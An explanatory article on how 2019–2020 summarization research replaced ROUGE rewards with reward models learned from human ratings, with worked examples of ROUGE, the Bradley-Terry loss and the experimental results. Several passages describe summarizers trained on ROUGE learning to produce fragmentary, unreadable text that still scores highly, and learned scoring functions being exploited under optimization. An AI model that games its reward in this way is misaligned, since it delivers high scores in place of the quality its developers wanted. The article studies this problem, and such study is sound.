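# Replacing ROUGE with rewards learned from human judgments in summarization, 2019 to 2020

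## What did ROUGE measure, and why were summarizers trained on it?

Automatic summarization turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main information. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly trained neural networks to do it. To compare these systems, and later to train them, they wanted a measure of summary quality that a computer could calculate without human judges. For years they usually used ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a summary shares with a human-written summary of the same document.

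In 2019 and 2020, three papers described training summarizers on human judgments instead of ROUGE. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a network on people's ratings of summaries, then trained summarizers to score well with that network. The same month, a team at the AI company OpenAI that included Daniel Ziegler did something similar using people's comparisons between summaries. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, did this with larger models and supervised the people making the comparisons much more closely. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and has since become a common stage in training large language models.

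### Computing the score

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004. It scores a candidate summary by comparing it with a reference summary, the human-written one that a dataset supplies for each document. Researchers mostly report three versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

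A count becomes a score in two ways. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of words (or pairs) in the reference; precision is the same number divided by the length of the candidate. The usual figure, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Earlier work had mostly used recall with a cap on length. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, gave two reasons for switching to F1. The cap differed between datasets, which made results hard to compare, and recall without a cap favours long summaries because an extra word can never lower it. F1 penalises the extra words because it also takes precision into account.

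Take the reference "the dog bit the man" and three candidates.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| the dog bit the man in the park on sunday | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| a dog has bitten someone | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The first candidate reverses the meaning of the reference but uses exactly the same five words, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. Three of its four word pairs ("the man", "bit the", "the dog") also occur in the reference, and the longest common subsequence, "the bit the", covers three of the five words. The second candidate repeats the whole reference and adds a place and a day, which lowers its ROUGE-1 score by a third whether those details are padding or useful information. The third describes the event correctly but scores close to zero because it shares only the word "dog" with the reference.

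The example is contrived, of course. A fifty-word summary that shares many word pairs with a good reference will usually share some of its content too, and that is why the score was of any use. But nothing in the computation depends on whether a summary is true, or even on whether it is a sentence. (Papers usually multiply the scores by 100, so a ROUGE-1 of 41 means 0.41.)

### Two kinds of summary and two datasets

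*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) divides summarizers into two kinds. An extractive system assembles its summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive system may use words and phrases that are not in the source, as people generally do when they summarize. Extraction is easier because copied sentences are already grammatical and mostly accurate. Unlike an extractive system, an abstractive one can paraphrase and generalize, but it can also invent facts.

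Much of the research on both kinds relied on CNN/DM, a dataset of news articles from the websites of CNN and the Daily Mail. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) first collected the articles for *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, to create reading-comprehension questions in bulk. Both sites supplement their articles with a few bullet points that sum up parts of the story. The researchers gathered about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail and made questions by blanking out one name at a time in the bullets. Nallapati and colleagues then joined each article's bullets back together and used the result as a reference summary of several sentences. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 article-summary pairs for training and 11,490 for testing. Its articles average 781 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and its summaries average 56.

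News stories tend to put the main points first, so copying the opening is a good way to summarize them. The lead-3 baseline, which requires no learning, takes the first three sentences of the article. See and colleagues measured it at 40.34 ROUGE-1, against 39.53 for their best abstractive model. That gap is well outside the 95 percent confidence interval of at most 0.25 points either way, though the gap on ROUGE-L was only 0.19. Some of lead-3's advantage is fair, but some probably comes from the metric, because an abstractive system's scores are lower whenever it replaces one of the reference's words with a synonym.

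The other dataset, TL;DR, is named after the internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" and contains Reddit posts with short summaries by their writers. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts on topics a general reader could follow, with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would have less influence on judgments of quality. They preferred TL;DR to CNN/DM because extraction does poorly on it, whereas on CNN/DM the people they paid to judge summaries liked lead-3 better than the references.

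A sample post from Stiennon and colleagues shows how personal a reference summary can be. A 20-year-old man asks for advice before a first date at the beach with someone he met at a festival a few days earlier. His own summary, which serves as the reference, says he is "going to the beach, terrified" and asks what to bring. It leaves out how recently they met. A model the researchers had trained on such summaries correctly included that fact, but could earn no credit for it under ROUGE.

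### From imitation to reward

The ordinary way to train a summarizer is to have it imitate reference summaries. At each step, the network receives the article and the preceding words of the reference summary, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next word in the reference, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the words in the references. This is supervised learning, and a model trained this way, without human feedback, is called a supervised baseline in comparisons with RLHF.

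Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) identify two weaknesses of imitation in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. The first, called exposure bias, is that the network always continues human-written text during training but has to continue its own in use, so an early mistake leads to later ones. The second is that a document has many good summaries, but the loss rewards only one. If the reference continues "the dog" with "bit", the loss penalizes probability placed on "attacked" as much as probability placed on "licked". Stiennon and colleagues similarly object that the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. They add that imitation trains the network to reproduce bad references as well as good ones.

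Reinforcement learning trains a summarizer on how good its own summaries are, rather than on how likely it considers the reference summary. It treats the summarizer as a policy, which here means a probability distribution over possible summaries of a given text. In each round of training, the policy samples a complete summary word by word, and a reward function assigns a single number to the whole summary. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make summaries with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

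"High" needs a standard of comparison, and Paulus and colleagues took theirs from the policy itself. For each article they produced one summary by random sampling and a second by choosing the most probable word at every step. The loss was

(reward of the most-probable-word summary − reward of the sampled summary) × log-probability of the sampled summary

If the sampled summary scores 0.45 and the other scores 0.40, the term in brackets is −0.05, and reducing the loss makes the sampled summary more probable. If the scores were reversed, reducing the loss would make it less probable. The same difference in scores applies to every word of the sample, so a clumsy clause in an otherwise high-scoring summary also becomes more probable.

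Reinforcement learning requires only the reward's value, not how it was computed, so it can train a summarizer on ROUGE. Imitation learning follows the slope of its loss, and ROUGE has no usable slope because a tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no words in the summary and so leaves the score the same.

The practical reasons for training on ROUGE were at least as strong. ROUGE takes little computation, and the dataset already contained the reference summaries. Paulus and colleagues had 287,113 training articles, and each pass through them required scoring new summaries. Their human evaluation, done at the end, covered only 100 articles. The field also ranked papers by ROUGE, so training on it directly optimized the score by which a system would be judged. See and colleagues reported in their abstract that they had beaten the best earlier abstractive system "by at least 2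 ROUGE points", and the first result in the abstract of Paulus and colleagues is a ROUGE-1 score. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues called ROUGE the most widely used reward for summarizers trained by reinforcement learning. The four such systems from 2018 in their results table all used ROUGE-L, alone or with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

It was publicly known early on that training on ROUGE could raise scores while making summaries less readable. When Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L alone, ROUGE-1 on CNN/DM rose from 38.30 for the supervised model to 41.16, but readability, which human raters scored from 1 to 10, fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary of a Formula 1 report ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still scored 50.00, against 41.58 for the supervised model's version. Combining the ROUGE reward with the imitation loss gave a lower ROUGE-1 of 39.87 but raised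 readability to 7.04, the highest of the three models. This made the reward tolerable, but the policy was still trained to increase the same score.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

Although ROUGE is crude, the field relied on it to decide which summarization systems were better. Böhm and colleagues explain that when ROUGE scores are averaged over many documents, they rank systems fairly well by the standard of human judges. But the scores barely distinguish good summaries of a single document from mediocre and bad ones, a weakness they measured on 2,500 rated summaries.

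ROUGE can rank systems reliably even if it scores individual summaries poorly, because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system A's summaries should score one point higher than system B's, and that ROUGE's score for any single summary is off by about ten points in a random direction. Over the 11,490 test articles of CNN/DM, the error in the average difference shrinks to a little more than a tenth of a point, so A practically always scores higher. On a single article, A's summary outscores B's only about 53% of the time.

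A reward has to be accurate on individual articles. The loss above depends on which of two summaries of the same article scores higher, so a metric that is right 53 times in 100 gives very little guidance. CNN/DM adds to the problem because it has only one reference per article, which makes the comparison depend on one person's choice of words and details.

Some of ROUGE's errors are systematic, so they don't cancel over a long training run as random errors would. ROUGE consistently favours texts that reuse the reference's words, regardless of how they use them, and training a policy to score higher pushes it toward such texts. ROUGE can then fail to rank even whole systems correctly. Of Paulus and colleagues' three main models, the one trained purely on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 score, but human raters rated it lowest for both readability and relevance. This is a single experiment with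 three models, but it matters for training because a score that ranks systems well may stop doing so once models are optimized for it.

Böhm and colleagues concluded that a reward can be narrower than an evaluation metric. A metric has to work for summaries of every quality, from both extractive and abstractive systems, and on many kinds of text. A reward can serve a single task, as long as it distinguishes a document's best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. The researchers set out to learn such a reward from human ratings.

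## How did researchers learn a summary reward from human ratings?

Böhm and colleagues reused human ratings that Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang at Stanford had released a year earlier, rather than collecting their own. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) proposed making human evaluation cheaper by combining a few human judgments with an automatic metric such as ROUGE. The method saved only 7 to 13% of the cost, but the Stanford researchers had gathered thousands of human judgments to test it.

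Böhm and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, a network that takes an article and a summary and gives the pair a single score. Unlike ROUGE, it needs no reference summary, so it can score summaries of articles that have no human-written summary.

### What the labelers rated

The ratings cover five summaries of each of 500 CNN/DM articles: the reference, two from models by See and colleagues, and two from models by Paulus and colleagues. Chaganty and colleagues hired labelers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate each summary's fluency, redundancy and overall quality. They settled on a three-point scale because labelers disagreed more with a five-point one. Labelers also had to edit any summary they found fault with, which discouraged careless work and made the ratings more consistent. Rating a summary cost about $0.15, or $0.40 with the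 edits.

Böhm and colleagues report that five labelers rated each summary on a three-point scale of −1, 0 and 1. They averaged the five overall-quality ratings to get the summary's human score. For example, if three labelers give a summary 1 and two give it 0, its human score is 0.6.

These averages are noisy. For overall quality, Chaganty and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.28 between summaries and the same variance between ratings of a single summary. Averaging five ratings reduces the variance due to disagreement to 0.28 / 5 = 0.056. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the average rating from an unlimited number of labelers could then reach a correlation of only √(0.28 / (0.28 + 0.056)), or about 0.91, with the recorded scores.

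The true ceiling may be lower, because some summaries may have had fewer than five labelers. Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three people per item. They also count 10,000 judgments for the summaries and a question-answering task together, but five ratings for each of 2,500 summaries would make 12,500 for the summaries alone. With two labelers per summary, the ceiling would be about 0.82.

A more serious limitation is that the human scores probably contain little information about accuracy. Chaganty and colleagues set out to measure the quality of the language and left the choice of content to future work. They describe showing labelers a summary but don't mention showing them the article. A person who hasn't read the article can notice that a summary repeats itself or breaks off, but not that it names the wrong winner of a match. A reward model trained on these scores therefore has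 little chance of learning to check facts, even though it receives the article as input.

### How often do the metrics find good summaries?

Before training a reward model, Böhm and colleagues checked how well existing metrics agreed with the human scores. Among other measures, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the summaries in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. ROUGE-1 reached 0.290 and ROUGE-2 reached 0.259. Even the best of the twelve metrics they tried reached only 0.329. It used a neural network called InferSent to turn the summary and the reference into vectors (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), then measured how similar the vectors were.

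A rank correlation counts mistakes among bad summaries as well as good ones, but for a reward the top of the ranking matters most, because training makes the highest-scoring summaries more likely. Böhm and colleagues therefore defined a "good" summary as one that has a human score of at least 0.5 and ranks in the top two of the article's five summaries. They then calculated each metric's precision, the share of the summaries it picks as good that really are good, and its recall, the share of the good summaries that it picks.

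Precision and recall were both below 0.5 for all twelve metrics. ROUGE-1 had a precision of 0.392 and a recall of 0.428, which is hardly better than guessing. Picking two of an article's five summaries at random would find 40% of the good ones on average. Ties aside, at most two of the five can be good, so the average precision of random picks would be at most 0.40. Training a policy on ROUGE-1 would thus mostly reward summaries that people did not consider good.

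ROUGE is poor at finding good summaries, and much of its agreement with human scores may come from bad ones. Chaganty and colleagues found this pattern in question-answering data when they compared ROUGE-L with labelers' judgments of 1,455 answers. Low scores were common for both right and wrong answers, and 56% of all answers were right but scored below 0.5. Only 1.3% were wrong and scored above 0.5. If the same is true of summaries, ROUGE can steer a policy away from some very bad output but give it little help in choosing between a decent summary and an excellent one.

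### Two ways to fit the scores

A reward model starts with arbitrary weights, and training needs a loss that measures how far its scores are from the human ones. Böhm and colleagues tried two. The regression loss treats the human score as a number to predict:

loss = average of (human score − reward)²

A reward model's squared error can be small even when it ranks summaries in the wrong order. Suppose two summaries of an article have human scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Each squared error is only 0.04, but a policy trained on these rewards would learn to produce the worse summary.

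The pairwise preference loss looks only at the order. It turns the rewards of two summaries, A and B, into a probability that A is the better one:

P(A is better) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

loss = −log P(the summary with the higher human score is better)

If the rewards are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the exponentials are 3.32 and 1.49, and the predicted probability that people rated A higher is 3.32 / 4.81 = 0.69. If they did rate A higher, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If they rated B higher, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training then changes the weights to raise the reward of the summary people preferred and lower the other. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer, so it is more than twice as large in the second case (0.69 against 0.31) and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in a correct order.

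This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 0.69. The scores have no natural zero, and a reward of 1.2 is meaningful only when compared with another summary's reward.

Böhm and colleagues derived preferences between summaries from their average ratings, rather than asking labelers to compare summaries directly. They paired each article's five summaries in all ten possible ways, which gave 5,000 pairs in total. Ties add nothing to the loss. The loss also ignores the size of a gap, so a pair with human scores of 0.8 and −0.8 counts the same as a pair with 0.6 and 0.4. In the closer pair, one labeler changing one rating by a single step could produce a tie. Some of the preferences must therefore be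 little more than noise, but they still contribute to training.

### Turning texts into a score

In the main design of the reward model, an encoder turns the article into one vector and the summary into another. A small network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, takes the two vectors joined end to end and outputs the reward.

Böhm and colleagues tried three encoders. The CNN-RNN encoder uses a convolutional network to turn the words of each sentence into a vector, then a recurrent network to combine the sentence vectors. PMeans-RNN replaces the convolutional network with several kinds of fixed average over the word vectors, which leaves fewer weights to learn. The third encoder is BERT, a large language model already trained on general text. BERT produces a vector for every token, and Böhm and colleagues used the vector for a special marker at the start of the input to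 represent the whole text. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, too few for most CNN/DM articles, so they ran it over long texts in overlapping windows, moving 128 tokens at a time.

The researchers froze BERT's weights and trained only the small network on top. They did this partly because a model as large as BERT could easily memorize 2,500 summaries without learning what makes a summary good, and partly because the overlapping windows made fine-tuning compute-intensive. Freezing BERT also limits the reward model, since the small network can only use distinctions already present in BERT's vectors.

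They built one alternative, called SimRed, on an explicit idea of quality: a good summary should be close to the article in meaning and should not repeat itself. SimRed represents each sentence as a vector and measures the similarity of two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The reward is

0.85 × (average similarity between summary sentences and article sentences) − 0.15 × (average squared similarity between pairs of summary sentences)

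If a two-sentence summary has an average similarity to the article of 0.5 and its sentences are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9, the reward is 0.425 − 0.15 × 0.81, or about 0.30. If the sentences differ more, with a cosine of 0.3, the reward rises to about 0.41. The formula is easy to interpret, but it averages over every sentence in the article, so it doesn't separate the main points from the background. It would probably also miss a sentence that swaps two people's names, because the words would be almost the same.

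### How well did the reward models do?

Böhm and colleagues tested the reward models by cross-validation. They split the data into five parts and repeated the training five times, each time holding out a different part for testing. The table compares the average results for some of the models with those for three metrics that need a reference summary.

| Score | Uses a reference | Spearman | Precision | Recall |
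|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | yes | 0.290 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | yes | 0.259 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| Similarity of BERT vectors | yes | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| MLP with PMeans-RNN, preference loss | no | 0.354 | 0.502 | 0.556 |
| SimRed with CNN, preference loss | no | 0.396 | 0.499 | 0.549 |
| MLP with BERT, regression loss | no | 0.487 | 0.544 | 0.597 |
| MLP with BERT, preference loss | no | 0.505 | 0.556 | 0.608 |

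The best model, which combined BERT with an MLP and the preference loss, correlated much better with the human scores than ROUGE did, without using a reference summary. The encoder made far more difference than the loss. Switching from regression to preferences raised BERT's correlation by only 0.018. Böhm and colleagues report a significant improvement over the reference-based metrics and the models that don't combine BERT with an MLP, but not over the regression version. BERT's vectors were not enough by themselves, since in SimRed with the preference loss they gave a correlation of only 0.325, lower than the simpler CNN vectors did.

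The learned reward was still a rough guide to quality. About 44% of the summaries it picked as good were not, and it missed 39% of the good ones. Disagreement among labelers explains only part of this error, because it limits Pearson's correlation to about 0.91, but the best model reached only 0.531.

The test also didn't measure how well a reward model would score summaries from a new system, such as a summarizer that keeps changing as it trains. Every summary in the test, including the held-out ones, came from the same four systems or from the references. A reward model could therefore do well partly by recognizing a weak system's habits, such as repeating phrases. Chaganty and colleagues warned that, in their experience, learned metrics "have trouble generalizing to different systems".

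An evaluation metric usually scores whatever summaries a finished system produces, while a reward has to score summaries that a training algorithm has selected for scoring highly. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of text, training tends to push the policy toward producing it. This complicates the view of Böhm and colleagues that a reward can be narrower than an evaluation metric.

### Who had tried this before?

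Maxime Peyrard and Iryna Gurevych, working at the same Darmstadt laboratory as Böhm, had already learned a scoring function from human judgments and searched for summaries that maximized it. *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization* (2018) used data from the 2008 and 2009 rounds of an evaluation campaign in which more than 50 systems summarized sets of ten news articles, and trained assessors judged every summary for content and overall responsiveness. It also used a small German dataset. The score was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as how often a summary's word sequences occurred in the articles and how much the summary repeated itself, with the weights fitted by linear regression. To produce a summary, a genetic algorithm repeatedly recombined and altered sets of extracted sentences, keeping those with the best scores.

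The functions trained on human judgments predicted those judgments better than any of the baselines, but Peyrard and Gurevych found that they "behave badly under optimization". The rated summaries covered only a small range of feature values, and the search moved outside that range to summaries that the functions wrongly scored highly. To correct this, Peyrard and Gurevych generated many more summaries covering the whole range, scored them with ROUGE-2, trained another function on those scores, and combined it with the functions trained on human judgments. On the 2008 data, two human judges gave the resulting summaries an average of 4.09, compared with 3.65 and 3.78 for the two functions trained only on human judgments.

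When Böhm and colleagues trained this earlier method on their own data, it correlated only weakly with human scores, at less than 0.18. However, Peyrard and Gurevych had designed the features for extracts from sets of articles, not for abstractive summaries of a single article.

Other researchers at the laboratory tried learning from comparisons. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) describes an interactive system for summarizing a set of news articles on one topic. The system shows a user pairs of summaries, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the user's choices, and then uses reinforcement learning to find a summary that the model ranks highly. But in the experiments, a program made the choices, preferring the summary with the higher weighted sum of three ROUGE scores. Some runs included deliberate errors to imitate human mistakes. Seven people took part only at the end, to judge finished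 summaries on three topics.

A year later, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019) brought real users into the training. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych first asked 12 people to compare pairs of summaries, which took an average of 43 seconds per pair. The participants agreed with a ROUGE-based score more often when the two summaries' scores were far apart. Seven of the 12 chose the higher-scoring summary in one pair whose scores differed by about 1 point out of 10, and all 12 did in a pair that differed by about 5. The researchers fitted a more realistic simulated user to these answers and ran most of their experiments with it.

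In a later experiment with real users, seven people each made ten comparisons on each of three topics. The system learned a separate reward for each person and topic from these choices. Because ten choices contain so little information, it gave the learned reward and a hand-written scoring rule equal weight. On one topic, six of the seven people preferred the resulting summary to one made without their input; five did on another topic and four on the last.

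By contrast, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, learned one reward for use on any topic, but trained it on ROUGE scores instead of human judgments. Their losses included the same regression and pairwise ones that Böhm and colleagues would use, along with a variant that calls for a larger difference in reward between summaries that differ more in quality. The learned reward could score summaries on new topics without reference summaries, but it still approximated ROUGE.

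Gao and colleagues recount that Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Therefore, neither learning from human judgments nor the Bradley-Terry loss was new in 2019. Böhm and colleagues added a neural reward model that learned from real ratings and could score a summary of any news article, whether extractive or abstractive. They used the version with BERT and the preference loss to train two summarizers.

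## Did training on that reward beat training on ROUGE?

Böhm and colleagues tested the learned reward in two experiments on CNN/DM. In the first, they used it to train an extractive summarizer, which they compared with two other systems trained on ROUGE. In the second, they replaced the ROUGE reward in an existing abstractive system with the learned one. People preferred the summaries from the learned reward both times, but the second experiment gives much better evidence that the reward was the cause.

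### Choosing sentences from the article

The extractive summarizer, NeuralTD, builds a summary by adding one sentence at a time. A neural network estimates the value of any draft, meaning how good a summary it is likely to become. To choose the next sentence, the system calculates this value for the draft with each remaining sentence added, then samples from the probabilities

P(sentence) = exp(value of the draft with that sentence) / sum of exp(value) over all remaining sentences

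If three sentences remain and the values are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The system receives the learned reward only after it stops, because the researchers assumed that a reward function can judge only complete summaries accurately.

Most summarizers trained by reinforcement learning learn one policy from many articles and apply it to new ones, but NeuralTD trains a new policy for each article it summarizes. Gao and colleagues had argued that this is more efficient than learning one policy for all inputs, but that it had relied on handcrafted rewards, which gave poor results. The learned reward can replace those rewards, whereas ROUGE can't because a new article has no reference summary.

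Five people rated summaries of 30 randomly chosen test articles on a scale of 1 to 3, based on how informative and concise they were. The two comparison systems were Refresh (Narayan and colleagues, 2018) and a version of ExtAbsRL (Chen and Bansal, 2018) that only extracts sentences.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Mean rating | Rated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | learned | 39.6 | 18.1 | 36.5 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
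| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 18.2 | 36.6 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| ExtAbsRL, extractive | ROUGE | 41.5 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because of ties. The difference between NeuralTD and Refresh was statistically significant (p = 0.0088). All three ROUGE scores rank the systems in the reverse order of the human ratings. NeuralTD had a lower ROUGE-1 score than six of the seven other systems in the paper's comparison, and lower than the 40.34 that See and colleagues had measured for lead-3.

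Böhm and colleagues attribute ExtAbsRL's high ROUGE scores to the length of its summaries. They averaged 94.5 tokens, against 85.6 for NeuralTD and 83.4 for Refresh, and F1 tends to rise with length for summaries of 50 to 110 tokens. Böhm and colleagues also point out that four of ExtAbsRL's 30 summaries were repetitive and received an average rating of 1.2. But if 1.66 is the mean for all 30 summaries, leaving out these four raises it only to 1.73, so they explain little of ExtAbsRL's low rating.

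The experiment shows that a summarizer trained on the learned reward can get higher ratings from readers than two strong systems trained on ROUGE. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward, because NeuralTD is also a different kind of system. Such differences seem to matter a lot, since Refresh and ExtAbsRL were both trained on ROUGE and their ratings still differ by 0.61, more than twice the 0.25 gap between NeuralTD and Refresh.

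The researchers also gave NeuralTD a bonus, separate from the learned reward, of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. They chose this value by trying bonuses from 0.1 to 0.9 and checking the resulting summaries by hand. Favoring the opening sentences is a good rule for finding the main points of a news story, which the reward model probably could not have learned well from ratings of language quality. It's hard to tell how strongly the bonus influenced the choice of sentences, because the learned reward has no natural scale to compare 0.5 with.

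A version of NeuralTD trained on ROUGE would not have been a fair control, because it would have needed the reference summary of the article it was summarizing. But the researchers could have tested NeuralTD without the bonus, or with the bonus alone. They could also have asked the raters to judge lead-3, which would have shown whether NeuralTD did better than copying the article's opening.

### Changing the reward of one system

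The second experiment avoids most of these problems by using the full, abstractive version of ExtAbsRL with both rewards. In this system, an extractor selects sentences from the article and an "abstractor" rewrites them. Chen and Bansal trained the abstractor by ordinary imitation and the extractor by reinforcement learning, so changing the reward affects only which sentences the system selects.

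After each sentence it extracts, the original extractor receives a reward equal to the ROUGE-L score between that sentence and the sentence in the same position in the reference. If it extracts more sentences than the reference has, the extra ones earn nothing. At the end, the extractor also receives the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary.

Böhm and colleagues kept the practice of rewarding every step, but the learned reward scores whole summaries and has no reference sentence to compare with. They therefore scored the summary with and without the new sentence and used the difference:

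reward for a sentence = score of the summary with it − score of the summary without it

If the score is 0.4 after one sentence, 0.7 after two and 0.6 after three, the second sentence gets a reward of 0.3 and the third gets −0.1. The final step also used the learned reward instead of ROUGE-1. A weakness of this scheme is that the reward model has to score unfinished summaries, which the researchers had avoided with NeuralTD.

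They also made the new version stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. The original system's summaries were already about this long, so the cap kept either version from gaining an advantage through length alone. It also means we can't know from this experiment whether the learned reward would have led to much longer summaries without the cap.

Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 random test articles, this time also considering grammar and whether the summary was faithful to the article. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE (p = 0.0057). The learned reward's summary got the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version's for 15%. With the learned reward, ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, ROUGE-2 from 17.8 to 17.4 and ROUGE-L from 38.5 to 37.5.

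This is the cleaner test because the two versions share an architecture and the same rewriting component, and there was no bonus for the opening sentences. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the small sample, since the percentages correspond to 15 wins, 3 losses and 2 ties. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Leaving out the ties, the 95% confidence interval for the learned reward's true win rate runs from about 59% to 96%. That interval accounts only for chance in which articles were drawn, not for the preferences of the three raters or variation between training runs.

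Besides the measure of quality, the comparison also made a small change to how sentences earn rewards. The original extractor's rewards for individual sentences do little to discourage repetition. If the extractor selects the same sentence twice, the second copy is compared with a different reference sentence and can't earn less than zero. Only the final ROUGE-1 score penalizes the repetition. A reward based on the change in score when a sentence is added can penalize the copy immediately, even if the score is ROUGE. Suppose a 25-word draft shares 15 words with a 50-word reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.40. Adding an exact copy of the draft would typically leave the matches at 15 but double the length, so the score would fall to 0.30 and the copy would earn −0.10. Training the extractor on differences in ROUGE would have shown how much of the improvement came from this change alone.

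Böhm and colleagues may not have retrained the ROUGE version. After rounding, its scores match the 40.88, 17.80 and 38.54 that *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) lists as Chen and Bansal's published results. If they used the original system's output, small differences in how the two teams trained the extractor could also have affected the ratings. None of this seems likely to reverse the 15 to 3 result, but the 0.45-point gain is only a rough estimate of what the learned reward contributed.

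### The faults that remained

The abstractive system's summaries still contained factual errors. One article about a boxing match reported that Floyd Mayweather had been almost two hours late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

Training only the extractor could do little about mistakes like this, because the article's sentence was correct and the error arose when the abstractor rewrote it. At best, the extractor could have learned to avoid sentences that the abstractor tends to get wrong, but only if the reward model gave lower scores to summaries with such errors. It probably didn't, because it was trained on ratings that concern only linguistic quality, as Wu, Ma and colleagues (2020) note in *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning*.

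Böhm and colleagues suggest that such errors may explain why the abstractive summaries got lower ratings than the extractive ones. With the two systems trained on the learned reward, the abstractive summaries were rated 2.20 and the extractive ones 2.52. But when ExtAbsRL was trained on ROUGE, its abstractive summaries got the higher rating, 1.75 compared with 1.66. Neither comparison is reliable, because the abstractive and extractive experiments used different raters, articles and instructions.

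The abstractive summaries seem to have been less repetitive with the learned reward. In a sample of 20 articles, six summaries contained redundant sentences with the ROUGE reward and two did with the learned reward, a drop that could easily be chance. Less repetition would also account for only part of the higher ratings. In the extractive experiment, repetitive summaries scored about half a point lower than ExtAbsRL's other summaries. If repetition lowered ratings by the same amount here, having four fewer repetitive summaries would raise the average by about 0.1, less than a quarter of the gain.

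The paper's title includes the phrase "Learning to Summarise Without References", and its conclusion contrasts the 2,500 rated summaries with the 287,000 article-reference pairs that the best systems required. NeuralTD fits the title because its policy never uses a reference. The abstractive system still depends on references, because its abstractor learned to write by imitating them and the length cap uses their lengths.

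### Later tests

No one appears to have published a replication of either experiment. In the closest thing to a second test, published the same month, Scialom and colleagues took a supervised baseline and trained it further on several rewards, including ROUGE-L alone and a reward partly based on question answering. For the question-answering part, a program blanks out names in the article to create questions, and a model answers them from the summary. One score measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones, and another measures its confidence in the correct ones. The reward was a weighted sum of these two scores and ROUGE-L, with weights fitted to human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected.

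Three people then rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised baseline | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| with ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| with equally weighted reward | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| with reward fitted to ratings | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Here too, people preferred summaries from the model trained on the reward fitted to human judgments, and the model they found least readable scored highest on ROUGE. The gap in readability may be somewhat exaggerated, because Scialom and colleagues report weighting the reward and the imitation loss equally for the question-based rewards but don't clearly give the weighting for the ROUGE model.

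Their experiment also includes a model trained without reinforcement learning, a control that Böhm and colleagues lacked. Compared with this baseline, the fitted reward improved relevance but not readability, so most of its readability advantage over the ROUGE model exists because training on ROUGE made summaries less readable. The same could be true of ExtAbsRL, since Böhm and colleagues show that their reward worked better than ROUGE but not that it improved on an extractor trained only by imitation.

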